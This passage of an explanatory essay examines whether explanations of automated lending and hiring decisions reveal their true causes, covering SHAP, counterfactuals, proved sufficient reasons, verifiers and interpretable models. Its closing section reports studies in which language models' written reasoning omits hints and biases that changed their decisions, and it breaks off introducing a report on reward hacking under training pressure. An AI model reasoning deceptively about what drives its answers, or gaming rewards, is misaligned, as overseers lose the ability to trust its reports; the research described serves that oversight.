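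They then ran experiments on five standard tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals, and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks from different random starting points and computed attributions for 20 test cases per network. One task, *recourse*, was to tell whether raising or lowering a feature would give the higher output. The other, *spurious features*, was to tell whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature, which matters if, for example, an X-ray model might be relying on a hospital's watermark. The researchers determined the right answers by changing the feature by up to 10% of its range and running the network again.

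SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing on almost all the tasks. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. For Integrated Gradients, using each feature's lowest value as the baseline generally worked better than using its average, but users couldn't know that in advance.

As Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem does not apply to linear models. According to *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), Integrated Gradients for these models equals the feature's weight times its distance from the baseline. Anyone who knows that distance can divide by it to recover the weight, unless the distance is zero, as it is for f(x) = x in the table above.

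The theorem also does not apply to gradients, which always show whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in a feature. This is of little use to an applicant considering a large change, as the €60,000 income case shows.

The third escape is to stop using attributions and ask the model directly. If the output cannot change too abruptly, a tester who runs the model on enough altered inputs can answer a well-defined question as reliably as she likes. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 runs detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. (P's lender, which is easy to test completely, falls outside the theorem anyway, because its features are yes-or-no and the theorem assumes continuous ones.)

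### Shapley values as an answer to a different question

Defenders of SHAP can accept all of this. Shapley values divide the difference between one output and the average output among the features. The theorem shows that people cannot infer from this division what would happen if they changed a feature, but it does not show that the division is wrong. In 2020, Chen and colleagues, who include the two inventors of SHAP, had already replied to Kumar and colleagues that the right version of the method depends on its purpose.

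Their main example is the choice of baseline when features are related. To compute the expected output with some features unknown, SHAP has to fill in the missing values. The *interventional* version draws them from the whole population, regardless of the known features, while the *conditional* version draws them from people who share the known features. The two versions agree only when the features are independent.

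*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) illustrates the difference with a model that copies its first feature and ignores a second one correlated with it. The interventional version gives the second feature no credit, while the conditional version gives it some because knowing it helps predict the first. Similarly, Chen and colleagues trained a model on health records without body mass index, and the index still received credit when they included it as an extra feature in the conditional version. They suggest this could help detect bias by showing that a model relies on a protected attribute through proxies.

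They recommend the interventional version for a refused applicant. They trained a model to predict defaults on a peer-to-peer lending site, ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values, and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much more when they followed the interventional ranking. This is evidence that SHAP can guide someone towards a better score, but the model was a logistic regression, which is linear on the scale they measured, so the theorem does not apply to it.

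Kumar and colleagues found problems with both versions. The interventional version runs the model on combinations of features that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and the model's outputs for these can distort the explanation. A developer who knows this can design those outputs to hide discrimination. The conditional version requires estimates of how all the features are related, and adding a redundant feature changes its results.

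Suppose P's lender records both a district and a postcode, which always agree, and uses the conditional version with even odds. P's arrears now get −0.35, while the district and the postcode get −0.15 each. The lender's decisions are the same as before, but the arrears have become the largest single reason. The two location entries together get −0.29, which is smaller in size than the −0.33 that the address had alone.

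So the defence works only if the person receiving the SHAP values wants the comparison that SHAP makes. The Court of Justice suggested explaining how far different data would have changed the result, and people cannot rely on SHAP values for that kind of explanation when the model is complex.

### Disagreement between methods, old and new

Doubts about attributions began with images. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, or retraining it on scrambled labels, and checking whether the saliency map changes. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) reports that, under this check, some methods produced maps that did not depend on the model or the data. Such a map may outline a dog's head convincingly because it traces the edges in the photograph, regardless of what the network has learned.

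Later, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named the "disagreement problem". They compared how six methods ranked the features behind the same predictions, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey, reports that the median correlation was below 0.5. According to the survey, it is usually pointless to ask which of two methods is correct, because they rest on different assumptions about baselines and missing features. That is a fair defence of methods that measure different things, but not of a method that gives different answers to the same question.

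LIME can give different attributions for the same case each time it runs, because it samples at random. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs on the same case as SHAP's did. The study also tested the effect of sorting a number such as age into bands. In most of the settings tested, this changed LIME's attributions less than running LIME again did. The random variation may have hidden a real effect, so the result is not clear evidence that LIME is robust to banding.

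Newer methods have not removed the basic difficulty. Taimeskhanov and Garreau proved that if a method is complete and linear, and gives zero to features the model never uses, then its attributions for a smooth, nearly linear model are close to the gradient multiplied by the feature's distance from the baseline. A new method with the same axioms may therefore have the same faults as the old ones. Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose dropping all the axioms except linearity and building attributions up from very simple functions. In one version, a feature's attribution is the model's average output with that feature held at its actual value, which statisticians have long called *partial dependence*. There is still no agreed standard for a correct attribution. *XAI-Units* (2025) tests methods on small models built to have known correct attributions, but these still depend on a baseline.

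*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a separate result about retraining. When two features carry nearly the same information, equally good models may rely on either one. A ranking of features by importance that stays the same after retraining must then misdescribe some of these models, unless it leaves the order of those two features open. In lending, income and the debt-to-income ratio are a typical pair, and either may rank higher about half the time, depending on the random numbers used in training. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

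Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 separately trained models, which reduces the rate of reversals below 1% and shows interchangeable features as tied. The average is a more stable measure of what the data support, but someone refused by one particular model needs to know what that model relied on. If it relied on income, a report that income and the debt ratio are tied does not explain the refusal.

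### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people statements such as "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." Their definition specifies that all other variables stay constant. The person learns what would have produced a different result, without having to understand the model.

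To find such a statement, software searches for an input x′ that gives the desired output y′ and is as close as possible to the actual input x. Wachter and colleagues minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

and increase λ until the output is close enough to y′. The function d measures distance. They suggest adding up the changes in all the features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies in the data. This tends to change only a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

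A counterfactual explanation is easier to check than an attribution. Once the software has found the alternative input x′, anyone with access to the model can run it on x′ and see whether the output changes. If the model is deterministic, a changed output proves the explanation true for that case. But checking x′ doesn't show which other changes to the input would also change the output, or which feature values would have fixed the output whatever the other values were.

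The measure of distance largely determines which alternative people are told about. In one test, Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They then looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. For one Black student with an earlier grade average of 2.4 and an exam score of 28.5, the software changed the student's race to white under both distance measures they tried. With a plain measure, it also doubled the grade average to 4.8 and barely changed the exam score. With their preferred measure, it left the average unchanged and raised the exam score to 35.8.

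That change of race is evidence that the prediction depended on race. Wachter and colleagues point out that the absence of such a change does not prove that race was irrelevant. In the test, none of the counterfactuals for white students changed their race, although the same network had assessed them.

### Who chooses the counterfactual?

The lender's letter to P could truthfully have named the address instead of the arrears, since changing either one would have been enough to change the decision. Using a distance formula to choose between them does not make the choice neutral, because someone still has to decide whether clearing arrears is a smaller change than moving house.

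Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that partial explanations give decision-makers a new power over the people the explanations are meant to help. One lender might treat a year in a job as equivalent to $5,000 of income and another, with different data, as equivalent to $10,000, so their explanations would highlight different features. A lender could also explain how to qualify for the high-interest loan that is most profitable for it, and leave out how to get a cheaper one.

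Looking for the easiest change may also miss a feature that weighed heavily in the decision but that the person cannot change, making the result seem within their control. Barocas and colleagues contrast this approach with the "principal reasons" in US credit law, which are meant to identify what counted against the applicant. A person who wants to challenge a decision may most need to know about the feature that is hardest to change.

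One remedy is to give every short counterfactual. P would get two, and Q would get three, one for each pair of conditions. With a larger model, the list could be very long. Barocas and colleagues note that a varied enough set of explanations may eventually reveal the model itself, so lenders that want to keep their models secret have a reason to stop well before that point.

### Changing the input and changing the world

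A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the form, but the person receiving it usually has to change something in their life, which may change other features too. If P had to give up a steady job to move north, P would still meet only one condition and the lender would refuse again.

The difference can also make advice too demanding. In an example from *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020), a bank requires that salary plus five times the account balance reach $225,000. An applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000, for a total of $200,000. A counterfactual explanation might recommend a salary of $100,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a raise to $85,000 is enough, because it also adds $3,000 to the balance and brings the total to $225,000.

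Karimi and colleagues proved that changing only the features named in a counterfactual is, in general, guaranteed to produce the predicted result if and only if those features do not affect any others. In real life, income, savings, debts and addresses all affect each other. Karimi and colleagues therefore recommend looking for the set of actions that requires the least effort, and using a causal model of the applicant's circumstances to calculate their side effects.

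Such a model is hard to obtain. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a proof that, without knowing the full causal model, nobody can guarantee the result of following the advice. With only a diagram of which features affect which, a method can still find advice that works with high probability. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) points out that these results usually also assume that the lender's model stays fixed while the person acts.

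Lenders retrain their models. For this reason, according to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise. The lender would then have to approve P once the arrears were gone, even if its retrained model would refuse.

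## Can an explanation be proved correct?

A counterfactual explanation tells applicant P what would have changed the refusal. Researchers in logic and computer science have also studied how to find which entries on a form were enough to produce a refusal, whatever the applicant had written in the others. For some models, software can find these entries and prove that they were enough.

### Sufficient reasons

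A *sufficient reason* is a set of feature values that fixes the output whatever the other features are, with nothing superfluous in it. For a model f and an input x, a set S of features is a sufficient reason if

f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ that agrees with x on S

and no smaller part of S has this property. This is essentially the definition in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020). Other researchers call the same thing an *abductive explanation* or a PI-explanation, as Darwiche and Ji (2022) note in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*.

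*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) finds such a set by deletion. The method starts with every feature fixed at its actual value and frees one feature at a time. After each step it calls a *verifier*, a program that either proves that the output cannot change or finds an input for which it does. The feature stays free if the output cannot change, and otherwise goes back into the explanation.

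For P, who meets only the income condition, the method works like this.

| Feature to free | Still fixed | Can the lender now approve? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | arrears, address | no, at most one condition can be met | stays free |
| Arrears | address | yes, with a steady income and no arrears | kept |
| Address | arrears | yes, with a steady income and a northern address | kept |

The sufficient reason is therefore the arrears plus the address. P has no other sufficient reason, so a lender required to give one would have to include the address, which this lender left out of its letter.

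Applicant Q, who meets none of the conditions, has three sufficient reasons, because any two failed conditions are enough for a refusal. The order of deletion determines which one Q receives. If the lender's software frees the address first, it always returns the missing income and the arrears. That explanation comes with a valid proof, but Q never learns that the lender uses addresses.

The method can also return a longer explanation than necessary. Suppose another lender refuses anyone who is bankrupt, and also anyone who has both arrears and large debts. For an applicant with all three problems, the bankruptcy alone is a sufficient reason. But if the software frees the bankruptcy first, it returns the arrears and the debts, because neither can then be freed without allowing a different decision.

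A sufficient reason must include at least one feature from every counterfactual explanation, meaning every set of changes that would alter the output. Otherwise, those changes could alter the output while the whole reason stayed in place. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) describes this as a duality between "why" and "why not" explanations. P could have got the loan by changing the arrears alone or the address alone, so a sufficient reason for P's refusal must include both.

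A regulator could stop a lender from choosing among Q's reasons by demanding all of them. Darwiche and Hirth call the full set, joined by "or", the *complete reason*. For Q, it is "you failed at least two of the three conditions". Listing the reasons separately is often impractical because their number can grow exponentially, as *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) points out. If a lender required six of ten conditions, an applicant who met none would have 252 sufficient reasons, one for every choice of five conditions. Software can compute the complete reason quickly if someone has translated the model into a suitable logical circuit, but in the worst case that circuit is exponentially large.

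### What the reasons reveal about bias

Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as a person's postcode, would change it. They proved that a decision is biased exactly when every one of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature. If the address is protected, P's refusal is biased but Q's is not, because the missing income and the arrears are enough to determine Q's refusal whatever the address.

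Q's reasons can still reveal the lender's bias. One of them consists of the arrears and the address. Neither is enough on its own to guarantee a refusal, so the lender must approve some applicants who have arrears. These applicants must all live in the north, since the lender refuses everyone with arrears who lives elsewhere. Changing only the address of one of them would therefore turn an approval into a refusal. Darwiche and Hirth proved that, in general, a model is biased if and only if at least one of its decisions has a sufficient reason containing a protected feature. An auditor could detect the bias from the complete reason for Q's refusal, but not from the single reason that the lender would prefer to send.

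### The cost of a proof

A verifier can check the lender's rule by trying all eight combinations of answers. Neural networks need another method because their features can take too many values to try every combination. Each unit in a typical network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, where a and b can each be anything from 0 to 1. The sum lies between −1 and 2, so the unit's output lies between 0 and 2. A verifier carries such ranges through the network until it has a range for the final score. If that range lies entirely on the refusal side of the cut-off, the verifier has proved the refusal.

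The ranges are often too wide to settle the question. The verifier then splits the problem, here into the cases where 2a − b is positive and where it is negative, and computes narrower ranges for each. Each split can double the work.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard such questions are for different kinds of model with yes-or-no features. In the table, "fast" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Decision diagrams include decision trees.

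| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these features fix the output? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Do any k or fewer features fix it? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing k or fewer features alter it? | fast | fast | NP-complete |

Every known method for solving NP-complete or coNP-complete problems can take exponentially long in the worst case. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still. The middle row shows that finding the shortest explanation is easy for a linear model but hard for decision diagrams, even though many people consider a tree the most readable model.

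Worst-case results do not show how long a typical explanation takes, but experiments are not much more encouraging. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) explained the outputs of image classifiers. On a network with only 20 units of the kind described above, plain deletion took about three minutes per handwritten digit. On one with 230,000 units, even their faster software needed about four hours per digit and seven hours per colour photograph. The digit explanations contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average. The verifier had run out of time on every one of those pixels, so nobody knew whether they belonged in the explanation.

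De Palma and colleagues therefore proposed listing the unsettled pixels separately. This cut the time per digit to about 75 minutes. The software found actual changes of output for 207 pixels and left 249 unsettled. The proofs also covered only changes of up to a quarter of the brightness scale in each pixel.

Developers of verifiers compare their tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. The 2026 contest grew to 13 ranked tools. Its largest network had 138 million learned numbers, but some of the questions about that network concerned changes to a single pixel. The contest also included two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. These had only about 70,000 learned numbers each, because the proposers had shrunk them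 to make verification feasible.

Verifiers can also be wrong. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, did so once and solved 3,164 problems. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof whenever a tool reports that no counterexample exists, so that others can check the result. Many verifiers also treat the network's numbers as exact, although the network runs on rounded ones, so a verifier's result can differ from the network's in a case very close to the cut-off.

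### Probably sufficient reasons

Relaxing the requirement that the output never changes can make explanations shorter. In *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), a set of features is a *δ-sufficient reason* if the output stays the same with probability at least δ when the other features are drawn at random from some population. Setting δ to 1 restores the strict definition.

The choice of population matters, as it did for SHAP. In the lender's city, half of each group has a steady income and half has no arrears. 80% of group X and 30% of group Y live in the north. The table shows how often the lender would refuse someone who shares the named features with P.

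| Features named | Others drawn from group X | Others drawn from group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Arrears | 60% | 85% |
| Address | 75% | 75% |
| Arrears and address | 100% | 100% |

If δ is 80% and the population is group Y, the arrears alone are enough, so the letter that P received, which left out the address, would count as a correct explanation. If δ is 70% and the population is group X, the lender could instead name only the address. A rule that accepted probable reasons would need to specify both the threshold and the population.

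Estimating the probability by sampling weakens the guarantee further. Anchors, the best-known method of this kind, looks for a short condition under which the output usually stays the same, without access to the model's internals. According to *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), its search is not guaranteed to come close to the shortest such condition.

### Proving that a feature has no effect

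The same tools can prove a form of impartiality. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, separate the sensitive features s, such as sex, from the other features x, and require that

f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂) for every x and every pair s₁, s₂

A verifier can check this by comparing two copies of the network that receive the same x but different values of s. If it proves that their outputs always agree, the proof covers every possible applicant. A tester who changes the names on 3,000 applications can only conclude that the name rarely matters.

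Networks seldom pass such a check. Zhang and Sun cite an earlier study by Biswas and Rajan that applied one to 25 classifiers. The verifier found a violation in 19, reached no conclusion on six, and proved none fair. Zhang and Sun therefore build fairness in from the start. A network whose learned numbers are all zero is fair but useless, because it gives everyone the same output. They start from a less trivial network that a verifier has proved fair, then train it with adjustments that provably preserve fairness.

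A developer could get the same guarantee more easily by deleting the sensitive feature, which shows how little the guarantee covers. In effect, the proof establishes fairness through unawareness. The lender's rule already meets that standard, even though it approves a smaller share of group Y than of group X.

An auditor could also treat the address as sensitive, which would make P's case a counterexample. But someone first has to suspect the address. If the lender drops it and a postcode, a school or a shopping habit carries the same information, the gap between the groups may remain even though the proof about addresses is valid.

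### Models that people can read directly

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that developers should use interpretable models for serious decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards, mainly because post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". An explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If explanations match the model in 90% of cases, a tenth of them are false, and a person who receives one cannot tell whether it is one of them.

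This is a good argument against explanations that imitate the whole model with a simpler one. It does not apply to sufficient reasons, which can be exactly true of one case without reproducing the rest of the model. In practice, though, nobody can compute sufficient reasons for the largest models, so Rudin's advice still applies to those models.

One of her examples is a rule list that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. A court would read it from the top and stop at the first line that fits:

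1. A man aged 18 to 20: arrest.
2. Aged 21 to 23, with two or three earlier offences: arrest.
3. More than three earlier offences: arrest.
4. Anyone else: no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS produced this list from data on Broward County, Florida. It searches for the list that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so reduces errors by at least one percentage point.

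Even a list this short can mislead a reader about the reasons for a prediction. The first line applies to a 19-year-old man with five earlier offences because he is a man aged 18 to 20, which suggests that the result depended on his sex. But having more than three earlier offences is also a sufficient reason, so a woman of the same age with the same record would get the same prediction from the third line. For a 19-year-old man with no record, sex is decisive, and anyone who reads the list can see that and object to it.

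A *scorecard* assigns points instead. Rudin reproduces one with five items that predicts arrest within three years of release. Being 18 to 24 adds a point, being 40 or older subtracts one, and the other three items add points for earlier arrests. A 22-year-old with no earlier arrests scores 1, which means a 50% risk, and a 45-year-old with none scores −1, which means an 11.9% risk. Each point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7. The hypothetical lender's rule is also a scorecard, with one point per condition and two points needed for a loan.

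In an *additive model*, each feature contributes through a curve instead of a fixed number of points:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

A reader looks up the applicant's income on one chart and debts on another, then adds the results. The income chart might rise until income reaches €40,000 and then stay flat. This makes the score simple to work out, but it also means that the effect of debts on the score cannot depend on income.

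*Neural additive models* use a small neural network for each curve. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, show that this structure makes proofs much faster to compute. Their software calculates how far each feature, on its own, could push the score towards the opposite decision. It then ranks the features by influence and keeps the fewest top-ranked ones that guarantee the output. On the CREDIT dataset, it found the shortest possible explanations, averaging 3.8 features, in a little over two minutes each. Deleting features in a fixed order took about eight minutes and left 12.4 features.

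Reading the charts by eye can mislead, because developers usually draw each curve from sampled points, which can miss a narrow peak. Bassan and colleagues replaced the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples and then checked the resulting explanations. These were shorter and took only seconds to produce, but only 31% were sufficient on CREDIT and 25% on a home-equity credit dataset.

### Do readable models predict as well?

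Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. She reports that complex and simple models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful items such as age or number of offences. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms her team compared differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Understanding the results helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved accuracy more than a different algorithm would have.

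Rudin's best-known comparison is with COMPAS, which uses more than 130 items of information. On the Broward County data, it was no more accurate than the rule list above. The questionnaire is also so long that if clerks mistype 1% of the answers, about 73% of completed questionnaires will contain at least one error. COMPAS may be simple enough to understand, since Rudin thinks its documentation describes a model that people could read if the company published it.

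The case is much weaker for images and other raw data. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a rule list about pixels would not help, and Rudin accepts that deep networks have brought major gains in computer vision. She suggests making such networks partly interpretable, for example by having them compare a new image with earlier cases. Her claim that she has never met a serious decision that required an opaque model also partly reflects her own experience, which is mostly with tables of data.

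Making a network easier to verify, which is different from making it readable, also measurably reduces its accuracy. For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained so that small changes to a picture provably cannot alter the result. On a standard set of small photographs, one such network classified 84% correctly when the permitted change was very small, but only 57% when it was four times larger. Ordinary networks do far better on the same photographs.

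Rudin proposes that no one should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A milder version would only require organisations to report the accuracy of the best interpretable alternative. That would at least replace a general argument about whether interpretable models are less accurate with a figure for the task in question.

### Equally good models with different reasons

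COMPAS and the rule list reach similar accuracy by using different information. This is common, because past data rarely single out one best model.

Suppose a bank has records of 100 borrowers. Ninety had either both arrears and low savings or neither. Model A refuses anyone with arrears, and model B refuses anyone with low savings, so they make the same decision about those 90 and opposite decisions about the other ten.

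| Borrowers | Number | Defaulted | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrears only | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Low savings only | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Each model is right about five of the ten, so they are equally accurate. A new applicant with both arrears and low savings is refused under both models. The sufficient reason is the arrears under model A and the low savings under model B. Each explanation is provably correct for its own model.

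The bank may not have deliberately chosen between the two, since chance in training can decide which of two overlapping features a model relies on. An applicant with arrears but good savings would get a loan from one model and not from the other, and a proved explanation of the refusal would not show that an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. However, this also helps Rudin's case, because if many different models fit the data equally well, one of them is more likely to be simple enough to read.

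### What the proof covers

A proof that a reason is sufficient holds for one fixed model and a stated range of inputs. If that range includes impossible combinations of features, the explanation may include a feature that matters only for those combinations. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that the guarantee also usually covers the model's decision but not its confidence. For example, the same reason could apply to two applicants classified as high-risk, one by a narrow margin and the other by a wide one.

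An explanation can be proved correct even when the model is wrong about the world. Rudin describes a neural network for X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", printed on images from mobile machines. For some patient, the pixels forming that word might be part of a valid sufficient reason for the network's output. The explanation would be true, and a doctor who read it would have good grounds to ignore the network's advice. During the 2018 California wildfires, a commercial model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while residents found ash on their cars. A proof of which readings determined that output would not have made the rating correct.

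A proof does not make an explanation understandable either. A list of 452 pixels is little use to a person, even if it is proved correct. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure of computational difficulty is the right notion of interpretability for people. "Your arrears and your address were enough for a refusal, whatever your income" is short and provably true, but P might still take it to mean that clearing the arrears would not help, when doing so would be enough to get the loan.

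## Do a language model's stated reasons or its inner workings reveal the causes?

Suppose the lender replaces its three-condition rule with a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The lender gives the model P's application letter and asks for a decision. The model writes two paragraphs about P's income and arrears, followed by the word "refuse". These paragraphs are the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Nobody can compute a proved sufficient reason for a model of this size, so the lender might send P the paragraphs as an explanation instead.

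Models write this reasoning because it improves their answers. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step, so for a harder problem it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back as input for the next step. These notes help produce the answer, but they are also output like any other text the model writes, and nothing in the way the program runs ensures that they include everything that affected the answer.

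Suppose P's letter mentions that P attends a mosque. The model still has the whole letter as input when it produces its answer, so the remark could affect the answer directly, whatever the written reasoning contains. The remark could also change the reasoning, for example by leading the model to describe the arrears as more serious, which could then lead to the refusal. In the second case the written reasoning is a cause of the refusal, but a reader still would not learn from it that the remark about the mosque made the difference.

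### Early tests of written reasoning

Researchers usually test a model's written reasoning by changing one thing in the input. If the answer changes but the reasoning does not mention that thing, it has left out a cause.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues biased multiple-choice prompts towards a wrong answer. In one method, they showed the model worked examples in which the right option was always (A). Accuracy fell by as much as 36% across 13 kinds of task. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong options and hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

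Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested the same idea on models trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers added hints about the answer to the questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did 39%.

Other researchers have changed the reasoning instead of the question. They cut it short or insert a mistake, then let the model finish. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on the reasoning. The results vary widely between tasks, which fits Hashim's account. A model needs written reasoning to multiply large numbers, so that reasoning is likely to contain the steps that affected the answer. A decision about a loan application takes little calculation, and a model could reach it without writing any reasoning. The evidence that written reasoning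 is informative on hard problems therefore gives P only limited support.

### Influences that models do not mention

Hints in exam questions are artificial. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for *unverbalised biases* in decisions about people, which are factors that shift a model's decisions but are not cited in its written reasoning. The study tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications.

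A letter, unlike the lender's form, has no fixed list of features to test, so Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model read 30 applications from each set and propose concepts that might matter, such as religion or a formal tone. Software then wrote two versions of each application, one that promoted the concept and one that removed or reversed it. Another model checked whether the rewriting had changed anything else, which eliminated 42% of the proposed concepts.

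Let n₊ be the number of applications that the model accepts only in the first version, and n₋ the number that it accepts only in the second. If the concept has no effect, the two numbers should be about equal. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data, computes

(n₊ − n₋)² / (n₊ + n₋)

and a large result means that the imbalance is unlikely to be due to chance. Arcuschin and colleagues also tightened the threshold to allow for the number of concepts they were testing. To count as unverbalised, a concept had to pass this test, and the written reasoning could cite it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

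| Task | Unmentioned influences, with the number of models (out of seven) |
|---|---|
| Hiring | female candidates favoured (5), Black-sounding names favoured (5), Spanish favoured (1) |
| Loans | female applicants favoured (5), good English (3), formal tone (2), minority ethnicity (2), minority religion (1) |
| Admissions | minority applicants favoured (4), female applicants favoured (3) |

The religion result came from Claude Sonnet 4. When applications differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation, the approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for minority religions than for majority ones. Only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed cited religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, neither response cited religion, but one described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern and the other described it as outweighed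 by the applicant's creditworthiness.

The size of the effect and its reported significance imply that about 350 of the 2,500 decisions changed, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. This imbalance is good evidence that religion influenced the model. But the researchers collected only one response to each version, so some of the changes may be random variation between runs, which makes any single changed decision much weaker evidence.

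To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain concepts. The method found 85% of these planted biases and always got the direction right. When they told the model to state its bias openly, the method correctly excluded that bias every time.

The individual results are less certain than the general pattern. For a third of the detected effects, the 95% confidence interval included zero. But every detected gender effect favoured women and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group, which would be unlikely if the results were mostly noise. All the job applications were for software engineering, so the preference for women might not appear in an application for a nursing post.

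### Influences that models do mention

The models also cited many influences. In hiring decisions, these included living close to the job and having international experience. In loan decisions, the other six models cited religion too often for it to count as unverbalised.

xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was by far the most open. It mentioned one race-related concept in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions decisions it cited an applicant's background as a point in their favour ("adds diversity value"), while in loan decisions it described such details as irrelevant to the finances. Arcuschin and colleagues count a concept as mentioned even when the reasoning dismisses it. This rule is generous because a model could write that religion is irrelevant and still be influenced by it. The method would not flag that false denial, even though it would be worse than not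 mentioning religion at all.

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean a systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair. Good English might be a legitimate consideration for some jobs, in which case relying on it without saying so would not be discrimination.

Newer models have replaced all seven, and there seems to be no comparable published test of the strongest models of late 2026. QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason at length, had as many unverbalised biases on loans as its ordinary counterpart, so more training in reasoning may not have solved the problem.

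Tests that ignore the stated reasons cover more models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models, each on more than 24,000 pairs of job applications. The older GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points. Each of these models also either showed no significant gender gap or favoured women. Favouring either side is not impartial in Gert's sense. Developers may have overcorrected when training the later models against familiar forms of discrimination, but an audit of outcomes cannot confirm that.

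Telling a model to be impartial helps only a little. In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on 70 requests, such as a mortgage or a work visa, while varying the applicant's age, gender and background. For a typical request in English, GPT-4o's probability of answering yes was about 88% for a 65-year-old European-American man and 91% for an African-American man of the same age. They then added instructions, one of which required identical answers regardless of age, name, gender or ethnicity. The most effective instruction narrowed the gap between the most and least favoured groups by 27% on average. Both models are now obsolete, but a lender should not treat giving a model such an instruction as evidence that the model follows it.

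### What happens when training puts pressure on the reasoning

A lender that found mentions of religion in its model's reasoning might try to train them out. Evidence from a different kind of task suggests that this could make the problem worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google looked at the run's effect on *reward hacking*, scoring well through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended.

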